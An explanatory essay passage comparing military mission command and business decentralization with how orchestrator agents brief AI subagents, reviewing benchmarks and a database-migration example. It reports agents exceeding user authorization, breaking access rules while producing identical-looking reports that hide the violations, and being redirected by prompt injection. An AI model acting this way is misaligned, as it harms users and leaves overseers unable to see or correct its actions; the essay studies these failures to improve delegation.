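| Joe's group | Get critical products to market faster | So that sales staff can stop the loss of market share by year-end |
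| One of Joe's managers | Identify the critical products | So that the group can get them to market faster |

Bungay's rule is that a subordinate's "why" should be the superior's "what". The last row follows this rule, but Joe's row does not. He has taken his purpose from the technology group's "why" and reduced it from increasing revenue to stopping a loss. The smaller aim may be sensible in a recession, but his superiors might not agree.

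They hear about the change in Joe's backbrief, and may also realize that their own instructions need revising. Bungay also recommends that managers who report to the same person give their backbriefs together. Suppose the manager choosing the critical products plans to finish in June, while the manager developing them plans to start in March. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but if Joe hears them together, he can ask for the first few products to be chosen by March.

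Part of Joe's bonus depends on how many new products his group delivers, so he would earn more for finishing eight easy products than three that customers badly need. He promises his staff that he will renegotiate the group's targets. Bungay supposes that Joe's superiors would probably agree. A real manager whose superiors refused would have to choose between following the intent and protecting his pay.

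### Bungay's evidence

Joe can illustrate the method but can't show that it works, because Bungay invented him, drawing on his own experience as a consultant and teacher. In *Closing Implementation Gaps* (strategy+business), the management writer David Hurst calls the book's invented management sessions its least satisfactory part. He suspects that for the method to work, a company would have to train its staff as rigorously as the German General Staff or Toyota did.

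Bungay's other evidence is military history and the experience of real companies. Jack Welch, who became head of General Electric in 1981, quoted Moltke in a speech that year and called his own approach "planful opportunism". Welch is one admired executive who did many other things at the same time, so his example is weak evidence. The German army's record is also weak evidence, for the same reasons that complicate Dupuy's figures.

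Bungay has also spent years using the method with clients. In Strategy Meets Reality Podcast's *How Mission Command Solves The Strategy–Execution Gap*, he says he thinks he hasn't had a failure yet. But he is judging his own work, and it would help to know what he would have counted as a failure. His clients also chose to hire him, so they were probably willing to change, and his claim lacks a comparison with similar companies that spent the same time and money on something else.

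### Decentralized firms in the 2008 crisis

Economists have much better evidence on whether companies gain by letting local managers decide. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, found that decentralized firms did better than centralized ones in the industries hit hardest by the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

Managers have long disagreed about whether to centralize or decentralize in a crisis. Aghion and colleagues recall an argument at DuPont during the depression of 1920–21. One senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, while another wanted to decentralize so that each business could adapt. DuPont decentralized in September 1921 and recovered. Managers were still getting both kinds of advice in 2009, when the Economist Intelligence Unit published an article for decentralization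 in June and one for centralization in December.

The researchers used two samples. The first came from telephone interviews, mostly in 2006, with plant managers at medium-sized manufacturing firms in ten countries. It included sales figures for 1,330 firms. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided about new products, sales and marketing, and hiring. The researchers combined the answers into one score. The second sample covered about 8,800 American plants whose managers had answered similar questions in a census survey.

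In the first sample, in industries whose exports had fallen, sales shrank by about 11.8 percent a year at the more centralized firms and 8.2 percent at the more decentralized ones. Over three years, this would compound to losses of about 31 percent and 23 percent. In industries whose exports had not fallen, the two kinds of firm did almost equally well. The pattern was nearly the same among the American plants.

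Decentralization seems to have helped because conditions were changing quickly. Aghion and colleagues measured how many products American plants added or dropped, and found that decentralized plants had a larger advantage in industries where this number had risen most. The benefit came mainly from letting plant managers decide about products and sales, and much less from letting them decide about hiring and investment. This fits Bungay's argument, since a plant manager is likely to notice a change in what customers want before headquarters does.

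The study can't prove that decentralization caused the difference, because firms weren't randomly assigned to be centralized or decentralized. Decentralized firms might have had some other strength that mattered only in a crisis. The result held when the researchers tested several such explanations, including better management, better-educated staff and lower debt, and when they compared plants within the same firm. The two kinds of firm had grown at similar rates before the crisis, so the decentralized ones had not been better all along.

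A stronger test would need something that made some firms decentralize but had no other effect on their sales. The researchers found no good candidate. They tried trust between people in the region around a firm's headquarters, and firms in high-trust regions did better in the downturn. But trust can help a firm in other ways, for example by making suppliers more patient about late payment.

The researchers measured only who made decisions, which is the main limitation for Bungay's argument. A plant manager who had never heard what headquarters wanted would have scored as high as one with a clear intent and a careful backbrief. The results support giving local managers freedom in turbulent times, but they don't show whether shared intent makes that freedom more useful. A company with many similar branches could test this by giving them all the same freedom and training a random half in Bungay's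 procedure.

Aghion and colleagues also checked whether decentralized firms did worse when their parts needed to coordinate more, for example because they had plants in several countries. Only one of 17 comparisons gave a clear result, which is about what chance would produce. But the plants may not have depended much on each other, since a factory that changes its products seldom endangers another the way Kluck endangered Bülow.

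### Where companies differ from armies

Companies have no equivalent of military training. Officers spend years learning the same procedures and vocabulary, and an army at peace has time to rehearse. A company's engineers, accountants and sales staff learned their trades separately, and may each understand "critical product" differently. Most companies also work every day and rarely rehearse. But they find out every month what customers bought, whereas an army may go decades without testing its methods in a war. A company that starts with little shared understanding can build it quickly if its managers discuss those results.

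Employees who leave a company take with them their understanding of their superiors and colleagues. Armies have this problem too, since they regularly move officers between posts. But employees' freedom to leave also gives companies a reason to allow discretion, because capable people may resign if their managers control everything they do. Bungay told Acumen, however, that a few employees prefer exact instructions because nobody can then blame them if something goes wrong.

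Incentives are probably the most serious obstacle. Soldiers compete for promotion and medals, but a battalion commander isn't paid for each hill he takes. Many companies pay people for the results of their own department, and those people may work against the company's intent even when they understand it perfectly. As Alonso and colleagues showed, they also have reasons to exaggerate what they tell headquarters. A clearer briefing won't solve this, but companies can change how they pay people, for example by basing part of Joe's bonus on market share in Asia. Armies have much less room to do the same.

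A mistake in a company usually loses money rather than lives, and managers can often reverse it. A shop manager can try a new price for a week and drop it if sales fall, but a battalion can't undo an attack. Initiative is therefore less risky in most companies than in armies. The exceptions include chemical plants, where a local decision can kill people. One of Bungay's sample boundaries covers such cases. It allows a company to go for growth, but never at the expense of safety.

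Competitors do not usually destroy a company's communications, so one of Moltke's best reasons for initiative, that orders may not arrive, mostly doesn't apply to companies. Companies still have reason to delegate, because local managers know things that headquarters does not. But managers who can reach each other have less excuse for surprising each other. A company can let managers change their own methods freely but require them to call a colleague first if the change affects the colleague's work, a rule that an army under fire often can't follow.

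## How do AI agents respond to incomplete or detailed instructions?

Many AI agents that share a task can't ask each other what they need, as a manager can ask a colleague. They know only what another agent wrote to them before they started. Researchers can give thousands of agents the same task, remove one piece of information and measure what changes. Armies and companies can run such experiments only on a small scale.

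### How an orchestrator divides a task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It uses a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the results of a long search soon fill it.

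One solution is for an *orchestrator* agent to split the task and assign each part to a *subagent*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the AI company did this for a product that answers research questions. The orchestrator reads the question, makes a plan, and saves it outside its context window so that the plan survives if the window overflows. It then starts three to five subagents at once, each with its own brief, and they search separately and report what they found. The orchestrator starts more subagents if the findings are not enough. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, this system found them, while a single agent searching step by step did not.

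*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the orchestrator and its subagents are copies of the same model, so a subagent has the same general knowledge as the orchestrator. It can also look things up. But it starts with an empty context window, and receives the user's question, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other subagents' work only if the orchestrator includes them in the brief. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives its report but not the steps that led to it.

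Unlike agents in some other systems, Anthropic's subagents could not message each other while they worked, at least in 2025. The orchestrator also had to wait for them to finish, so it could not redirect a subagent that had misunderstood its instructions.

In early versions of Anthropic's system, the orchestrator wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the brief reasonably, but none knew what the others were doing. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It gives no figures for how much this helped.

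Lecture slides from UT Austin apply the advice to a small repair job. The subagent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date and return the cause, the evidence for it and one minimal fix. It may search two folders but may not edit any files, and it must stop after 12 minutes or when it has found one testable cause. The brief includes a goal and several limits on the subagent's authority, but it doesn't give the reason for the task, including who needs the schedule and what for.

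### Leaving out the goal, the context or the limits

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic test of incomplete instructions so far. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as reporting sales, scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a folder, and has seven versions of each. The full version gives the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). The other six each omit one of these or make it ambiguous.

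Three of their tasks show what this meant:

- **Goal.** The full brief told the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous brief asked for "a suitable summary" of the file. With the goal missing, the agent learned where the file was but not what to do with it.
- **Context.** The full brief for a sales report pointed to the authoritative data. The ambiguous brief left the agent to choose among the available sources. With the context missing, it also had no instructions for submitting the report.
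- **Constraints.** The full brief for scheduling a meeting banned the agent from opening protected profiles and validation material, which contained account details and credentials. The ambiguous brief banned only "clearly" secret material, while the descriptions of the tools made both items look useful for the task. With the constraints missing, there was no ban at all.

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. The researchers scored every run against the full brief, including any rules they had withheld from the agent. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and broke none of the brief's rules.

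| Version of the brief | Completed the task | Broke no rule | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
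| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents with unclear goals mostly left the task unfinished without breaking any rules. This happened in 80 percent of runs when the goal was missing. Agents with unclear constraints finished about as often as they did with the full brief, but when the constraints were ambiguous, they broke a rule in more than half of the tasks they completed.

Agents given ambiguous context also processed about 69 percent more text than agents given the full brief, probably because they spent longer searching and comparing sources.

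Vague goals also made results less repeatable. With the full brief, the same model in the same harness succeeded at least once in three attempts in 85 percent of cases, and all three times in 67 percent. With an ambiguous goal, those figures fell to 40 percent and 11 percent. So an orchestrator that gives several subagents the same vague brief can't count on them to interpret it the same way, even if they are copies of one model.

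### When do agents ask?

When the goal was missing, agents asked for information in almost a third of runs, compared with only about one run in 20 when the constraints were missing. In one run with missing context, GPT-5.6 Sol asked which company's transactions it should find and where to put the results.

This difference makes sense because a missing goal is much easier to notice than a missing constraint. An agent has trouble starting if it doesn't know what to produce, but a brief can look complete to it even when the constraints are missing. The battalion commander whose detailed order left out the artillery likewise had no reason to ask about it until he found the bridge down.

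Agents had more reason to ask when the constraints were ambiguous. The brief for the scheduling task told them to decide whether they needed the profile and warned them about secret material, but they asked in only 5.8 percent of runs with ambiguous constraints.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not completing the task. Huang and colleagues estimated the success rate if every agent that asked had then done as well as it did with the full brief. The rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing, because so few agents asked in that case. These estimates may be too high, since they assume a complete answer and ignore any rule the agent had broken before asking.

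The harness strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Across the incomplete briefs, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3 percent in the OpenClaw harness. Engineers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often without changing the model, but this would also cause more interruptions, some of them unnecessary.

### How much does AM-Bench show?

The zero in the last row of the table overstates how badly the agents behaved. When the researchers removed the constraints from the scheduling brief, they also softened the warnings in the tool descriptions and told agents to use any validation material that seemed useful. A careful person might have opened the same material. The result shows only that agents didn't guess a rule nobody had told them. With the full brief, they broke a rule in just 1.3 percent of runs. The results for ambiguous constraints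 are better evidence of poor judgment, because those agents had some warning.

To complete a task, agents had to produce the right result and carry out certain prescribed steps. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the checks on its output, but the run failed, partly because the agent had not listed the available tools first. Some of the fall in completion may therefore come from agents that achieved the purpose but skipped steps the incomplete brief no longer mentioned.

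Checking only the result is also risky, because an agent can break rules without changing the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports on a set of access logs in 12 runs, some with the full brief and some with ambiguous constraints, but it broke the access rules in five of those runs. An orchestrator normally sees only a subagent's report, so it could not have detected these violations.

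Of the five models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full briefs but the lowest average with incomplete ones. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and the ranking might change again with stronger models.

In this experiment's scenario, a user, not an orchestrator, wrote the briefs. The agent's position is similar in both cases, but the results can't show how often orchestrators leave a goal or constraint out of their own briefs.

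### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent can also exceed its authority when the request makes the limits fairly clear. If a user asks which emails she could delete, for example, an agent may delete some of them itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of such overstepping and turned them into 286 test tasks. Four models attempted each task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning settings. The forbidden action was technically possible in each task, but the agent could always finish without it.

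Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the model, harness and setting. Agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as agents in general. The overall rate was almost the same with low reasoning (19.3 percent) as with high reasoning (19.1 percent).

The researchers conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong for everyday use, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task included some pressure to do so. The true rate on these tasks may be higher, however, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

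In 87 pairs of similar tasks, agents overstepped more often when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). Developers may have trained models to recognise attacks better than the limits of an innocent request.

Agents could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal that went beyond the original request. In about a third of runs, agents consulted the user before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, amount of reasoning and type of task. But asking may not have caused all of it, because some tasks may have made the limit easier to notice, which would lead agents both to ask and to stay within it. To find out, researchers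 would have to require agents to ask first in a randomly chosen half of runs.

Agents also overstep outside published benchmarks. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an incident from that July in which agents it was testing acted outside their authorized scope.

### Does it help to explain why?

Lan and colleagues required their orchestrator to write each subagent's brief as if for a new colleague joining an investigation. The brief had to explain why the subtask mattered to the overall question, what the orchestrator had already established, what was still uncertain and which approaches had failed. They report that subagents given only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the orchestrator had confirmed.

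The whole set of instructions was tested with the model DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Search tools, but no subagents | 47.7 |
| The same, plus a tool for starting subagents | 50.0 |
| The full harness, with instructions on delegating, briefing and reporting | 57.7 |

The tool alone added 2.3 points, or about five questions, which could easily be chance. The instructions added another 7.7 points. This is more convincing, but it doesn't show how much the explanations in the briefs helped. The same instructions also encouraged the orchestrator to delegate more often, told it to make the main decisions itself, and required subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion. Any of these could have raised the score.

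The researchers then used the harness to train a smaller model. They recorded models delegating under these instructions, kept the orchestrator's work only from runs that ended in a correct answer, and trained the smaller model on it. In some runs, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents so that it had to check their reports more carefully.

Before this training, the smaller model never started a subagent, although it had the same tool and instructions. Afterwards, more than 70 percent of the orchestrator's tool calls on BrowseComp started a subagent. On some other tests, when it used the web itself, it mostly opened pages to check what its subagents had cited. Its score on the full BrowseComp test rose from 43.4 to 68.1.

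About a third of the improvement seems to come from the model getting better at research in general, rather than from better delegation. Without the subagent tool, the trained model still scored 52.0 on a sample of 200 questions, compared with 43.5 for the untrained model.

None of these experiments directly compares briefs that state only a goal, briefs that list the steps, and briefs that give the intent and the limits. AM-Bench's full briefs often combined a goal, steps and limits, and the published examples don't explain what the result is for. Its tasks also weren't designed to make correct instructions stop working halfway through, which is when an agent should benefit most from knowing the purpose. A direct test would give the same model all three kinds of brief, of similar length, and make the listed steps fail in some tasks.

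### When is it worth dividing the task?

Even a good brief can't include everything the orchestrator knows, so splitting up a task always loses some information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when the benefits of doing so outweigh the loss. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using models from three companies and six sets of tasks. In an *independent* group, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. A *centralized* group has an orchestrator, a *decentralized* group has direct messages between agents, and a *hybrid* group has both. Each arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

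| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, centralized group | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing, decentralized group | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game, all four kinds of group | 39% to 70% worse |

These are relative changes, so an improvement of 80.8 percent would raise a score of 40 to about 72. The researchers think groups do better at financial analysis because they can divide it into separate parts. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before, and a group has to use part of its fixed budget for messages instead of reasoning. Similarly, in the two-battalion model, acting separately does more harm when the parts depend heavily on each other.

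An orchestrator also helped to contain mistakes, because it could check results before combining them. By the researchers' measure, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized groups still amplified them 4.4 times. The orchestrator can catch only mistakes that are visible in a report.

Anthropic's results look much more favourable to groups. On the company's own research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic did not report giving both the same amount of computing. It says that groups use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for single agents, and that groups work mainly because they use more text on a problem. It also warned that agents can do less of the work in parallel on most coding tasks than on research. The two studies are compatible, since research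 questions often divide well and Anthropic let its group use more computing.

Groups of agents also fail much as badly run organizations do. Cemri and colleagues studied records of several multi-agent systems in 2025 and identified 14 types of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the failures came from how people had specified the task or system, 37 percent from poor coordination between agents, and 21 percent from inadequate checking. *LumiMAS* (2025) gives examples of poor coordination, such as agents that fail to share critical information or ignore what another agent has told them.

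These percentages show how the failures were distributed, not how often the systems failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, has a similar limit because it examined only discussions between agents that ended in a wrong answer. Some of the same communication problems may also occur in discussions that end in a correct one.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organization. Newer models have overcome some of the difficulties. Lan and colleagues showed that even a fairly small model can learn when to delegate. If their untrained model was typical, few systems could do this reliably from instructions alone. But most runs in AM-Bench still failed when the goal was unclear,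 even though its models were more recent than those Cemri and colleagues studied.

Better models may also reduce the need for groups of agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Single agents in AM-Bench succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with a full brief, so for similar tasks, writing one agent a complete brief would probably work better than adding an orchestrator. Dividing the work is still useful when a task is too long for one context window or its parts are separate enough for several agents to work at the same time.

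## What can groups of AI agents borrow from mission command?

Like a brigade commander, an orchestrator that splits a task among subagents has to decide how much to prescribe. Some writers therefore propose briefing agents the way armies brief officers. But Matei and Reed point out that mission command also presupposes highly proficient units whose leaders share an ethos and a way of fighting. The U.S. Army makes commanders responsible for preparing subordinates through education, training and experience before expecting initiative from them. AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

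| What mission command assumes | Do AI agents have it? | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Unevenly | Tests on the particular kind of task |
| Common training | Yes, if they are copies of one model | For mixed models, shared definitions in the brief |
| Trust built over time | Mostly not | A record of past results |
| Personal responsibility | No | Restricted permissions, and a person who answers for the result |
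| A duty to report | Only if someone imposes it | Automatic logs and stated conditions for reporting |

### Competence and common training

An army can guess what a captain can do from rank and schooling, because someone who can plan a company attack can almost certainly read a map. Language models are less predictable, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes their abilities as "jagged" compared with those of humans. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, cites tests that rate tasks by how long they take people. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that a subagent that handles the hard parts of a job will manage the easy ones. Nichols suggests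 certifying agents for particular tasks, much as armed forces certify units.

Copies of one model have more training in common than any two officers, but they can still interpret a vague brief differently. They also share blind spots, so a copy checking another's work may overlook the same error. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call heavy dependence on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could make many agents fail together. However, a developer who finds a flaw in a model can correct every copy, while an army has to retrain its soldiers.

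### Trust, responsibility and reporting

Officers come to trust each other by working together. A model normally forgets a session when it ends, unless the harness stores notes, so a delegator has to rely on records. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from the trust each delegator places in it for a particular task. Under their proposal, a little-known agent would work with spending caps and close supervision, and gain freedom as its record improved. They note that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. A record also becomes less informative when the developer changes the model. Nichols wants technical officers to retest a model whenever a unit retrains it.

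Subordinates also have to trust their superiors, but agents may trust theirs too much. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. If an orchestrator misunderstands the user, its subagents can pass the mistake down to the bottom of the hierarchy without any of them questioning it. An agent may also obey the wrong source. An officer who found a note in an abandoned house telling him to retreat would at least wonder who wrote it. But an agent receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide an order in a web page the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

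Nobody can court-martial an AI agent. Nichols and Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, agree on this but draw opposite conclusions. Freestone thinks agents can't belong to a chain of command. Nichols thinks they can, provided a human commander takes on the responsibility they can't bear. This would be less of a change than it sounds, because American doctrine already holds commanders responsible for everything their subordinates do. But a German officer who departed from an order also risked his own career, which gave him a reason to be careful. An agent has no such reason, although it also lacks the personal ambition that may have driven Steinmetz.

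Permissions can replace part of this restraint. In the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that delegates a task hands over only the permissions the task needs. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain of delegation where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and get new authority from a human. Accepting liability means little unless a company or an insurer will pay. And a person who answers for too many agents may take the blame for decisions he couldn't control. Nichols proposes trial units in which ten people, including a lawyer and a technical officer, command a force whose other members are all agents. Whether ten are enough would depend on how often the agents need a decision from them.

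Reporting is easier for agents than it was for Kluck. Messages take seconds, and software can record every action whether or not the agent mentions it. But someone still has to read the reports. An orchestrator has limited context, and a person who receives too many approval requests starts approving them without looking. Davidovic adds that a language model may decide for itself when to consult a human, and that even a written rule about consulting depends on how the model interprets it. Engineers can avoid this problem for simple limits by enforcing them with ordinary software, which can, for example, block any deletion of more than 100 records without interpreting anything.

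### Is ordinary language good enough for orders?

Freestone's main objection to commanding agents is that the language people use to do it is ambiguous. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must supply everything the computer needs. In conversation, people leave much unsaid because listeners can fill it in. Armies reduce the ambiguity by using standard formats for orders and having the receiver repeat a message back, but some intentions, such as the wish to avoid casualties, stay unwritten.

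An agent has to turn such language into exact actions. If a user asks for a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7", the agent must work out which Wednesday the user means, whether 7 is morning or evening, and how far from 7 is too far. Freestone expects models to improve but the language to stay just as ambiguous. He therefore advises the Australian Army to keep agents to low-stakes work such as translation and summaries, with backbriefs and human approval for any action outside the system. He also advises against letting agents communicate with each other, which, taken literally, would rule out orchestrators.

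Freestone gives good reasons to put more context into a brief than seems necessary. But officers act on ambiguous language too, so ambiguity alone doesn't show that agents are unfit for command relationships. Precise language also can't make up for missing information. The detailed order at the river was clear about the bridge, but it didn't help once the bridge was down.

Nichols relies much more on intent. As a hobby, he has run dozens of agents on computers in his basement since 2023 as if they were a military unit. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware, and he expects them to carry on within his intent when they can't reach him. He wants the Pentagon to try this with small units, starting with intelligence and cyber operations and excluding physical force. He argues that military planners are well suited to the job because they already define in advance when to abort and when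 to refer a decision upwards. His experience suggests that intent can be a practical way to direct agents, but he admits that nobody audits him and that he loses only his own money when they fail. He also doesn't compare the results with those of the same agents working from detailed instructions.

### When should agents follow a procedure?

Armies prescribe helicopter landings in detail, and agents need similarly detailed instructions when mistakes are serious or impossible to undo. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database, making a financial trade and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. The orchestrator can give a failed reversible task to another agent, but when an important irreversible task fails, Tomašev and colleagues want the agent to stop or a human to take over.

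People can check a procedure before agents use it, and software can compare the agents' logs with it afterwards. A procedure also removes choices that an agent gains little by making. Suppose improvising saves an hour on 99 jobs out of 100, but on the other job it destroys data that take 500 hours to restore. Over 100 jobs, improvising saves 99 hours and loses 500, so the agent should follow the procedure even though improvising usually works better.

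The procedure has to include what the agent should do when the procedure's assumptions fail. Stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through changing a payment system may leave customers unable to pay, so its instructions should specify a safe state to return to. Making the action reversible, for instance by keeping a full copy of the data for a month, is often better still, because the agent can then have more freedom.

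### Should an agent depart from an obsolete order?

In 1906, the German army's duty to depart from an obsolete order suited a force whose messages took hours while the enemy exploited every delay. Most agents can get an answer much faster, and waiting usually does less harm. Today's German army allows a departure from orders only when no decision can arrive from above in time, so an agent following this rule would usually have to ask.

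How sure an agent should be before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be. If asking takes 20 minutes and a wrong guess wastes 40 hours, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 20/2,400, or about 0.8 percent (assuming the answer is correct). If a wrong guess wastes only ten minutes, the agent should try without asking. The American advice to act when in doubt suits the second case much better than the first.

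Prompt injection is another reason for an agent to ask before abandoning its orders. An attacker could plant a false message that the orders are out of date, and an agent with a duty to abandon obsolete orders would be easier to fool than one that has to confirm the change.

Agents should still notice when an order has become obsolete. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call unanticipated behaviour that exceeds a commander's intent "insubordination by algorithm". But an unanticipated action can also serve the intent, as it did when the battalion used the ford. An agent could be allowed to change its method if it can undo the change, stays within its authority and doesn't affect other agents' work. Before making any other change, it should stop that part of the task and ask.

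Agents that lose contact, as Nichols expects his to, are harder to plan for. If waiting would do harm, they need a response that a human has approved beforehand, and the human has to decide how much damage is acceptable if the agents misjudge the situation.

### Illustration: moving a database

Suppose a company is replacing its customer database over a weekend. An orchestrator assigns the work to four subagents. Subagent 1 moves 200,000 customer records, Subagent 2 moves the customers' orders, Subagent 3 adapts the billing program, and Subagent 4 compares the old and new databases. The company will switch to the new database on Monday and erase the old one later.

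On Saturday, Subagent 1 finds 4,000 records with the status code X9, which no document explains. They have no email address, and the new database rejects records without one.

| Brief | What Subagent 1 might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Steps:* Export the records, convert the status codes using the attached table, load the records and report how many you loaded. | Leave out the 4,000, because the table has no X9, and report 196,000 | Subagent 2 loads orders that belong to no customer |
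| *Bare goal:* Get the customer records working in the new database by Monday. | Mark the 4,000 as active and make up email addresses | The billing program sends invoices to the wrong people |

A careful agent might ask about the records in either case, but neither brief tells it to. A fuller brief could read:

> *Purpose.* From Monday, staff must be able to serve and bill every customer correctly from the new database.
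>
> *Task and end state.* Move the customer records. When you finish, each record must be either in the new database or on a list of exceptions, with a reason.
>
> *Constraints.* Finish by 18:00 on Sunday. Keep all customer numbers. Do not invent missing data.
>
> *Authority limits.* You may read the old database and add records to the new customer table. Ask me before changing the table's rules. Only the company's data manager may approve a deletion.
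>
> *Neighbours.* Subagent 2 is moving orders, which refer to your customer numbers. Subagent 3 is adapting the billing program, which emails an invoice to every active customer. Subagent 4 starts checking when you finish.
>
> *Report* at once if you find records that the documents do not explain, or if you expect to be late. Continue with unaffected records while you wait.

With this brief, Subagent 1 should load the other 196,000 records, list the 4,000 as exceptions and report them. The orchestrator then tells Subagent 2 to hold back the matching orders and asks the data manager about the exceptions. She explains that X9 customers pay through a reseller and must never receive an invoice. The agents could not have worked this out from the purpose alone.

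The orchestrator can enforce some limits itself instead of relying on Subagent 1 to obey them. For example, it can give the subagent read-only access to the old database, whereas a brigade commander can't lock a battalion out of a shelled field. *Synthesized Command & Control* similarly proposes building the commander's intent and limits into military AI systems so that they apply continuously. A simple program that counts records may also be a useful check alongside Subagent 4. If Subagent 4 is a copy of the same model, it might also assume that the X9 records don't matter, but the count would still be 4,000 short.

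Before the work starts, the orchestrator can ask all four subagents for backbriefs and compare them. It might discover that Subagent 3 plans to test the billing program by emailing real customers. It can also have them rehearse the whole migration on a copy of the database, with a few strange records added, as many times as the budget allows. Armies can seldom rehearse so cheaply, and a rehearsal lets the orchestrator check the agents' actions as well as their stated plans. But it tests only the surprises that somebody thought to include, so the brief still needs its instruction about unexplained records.
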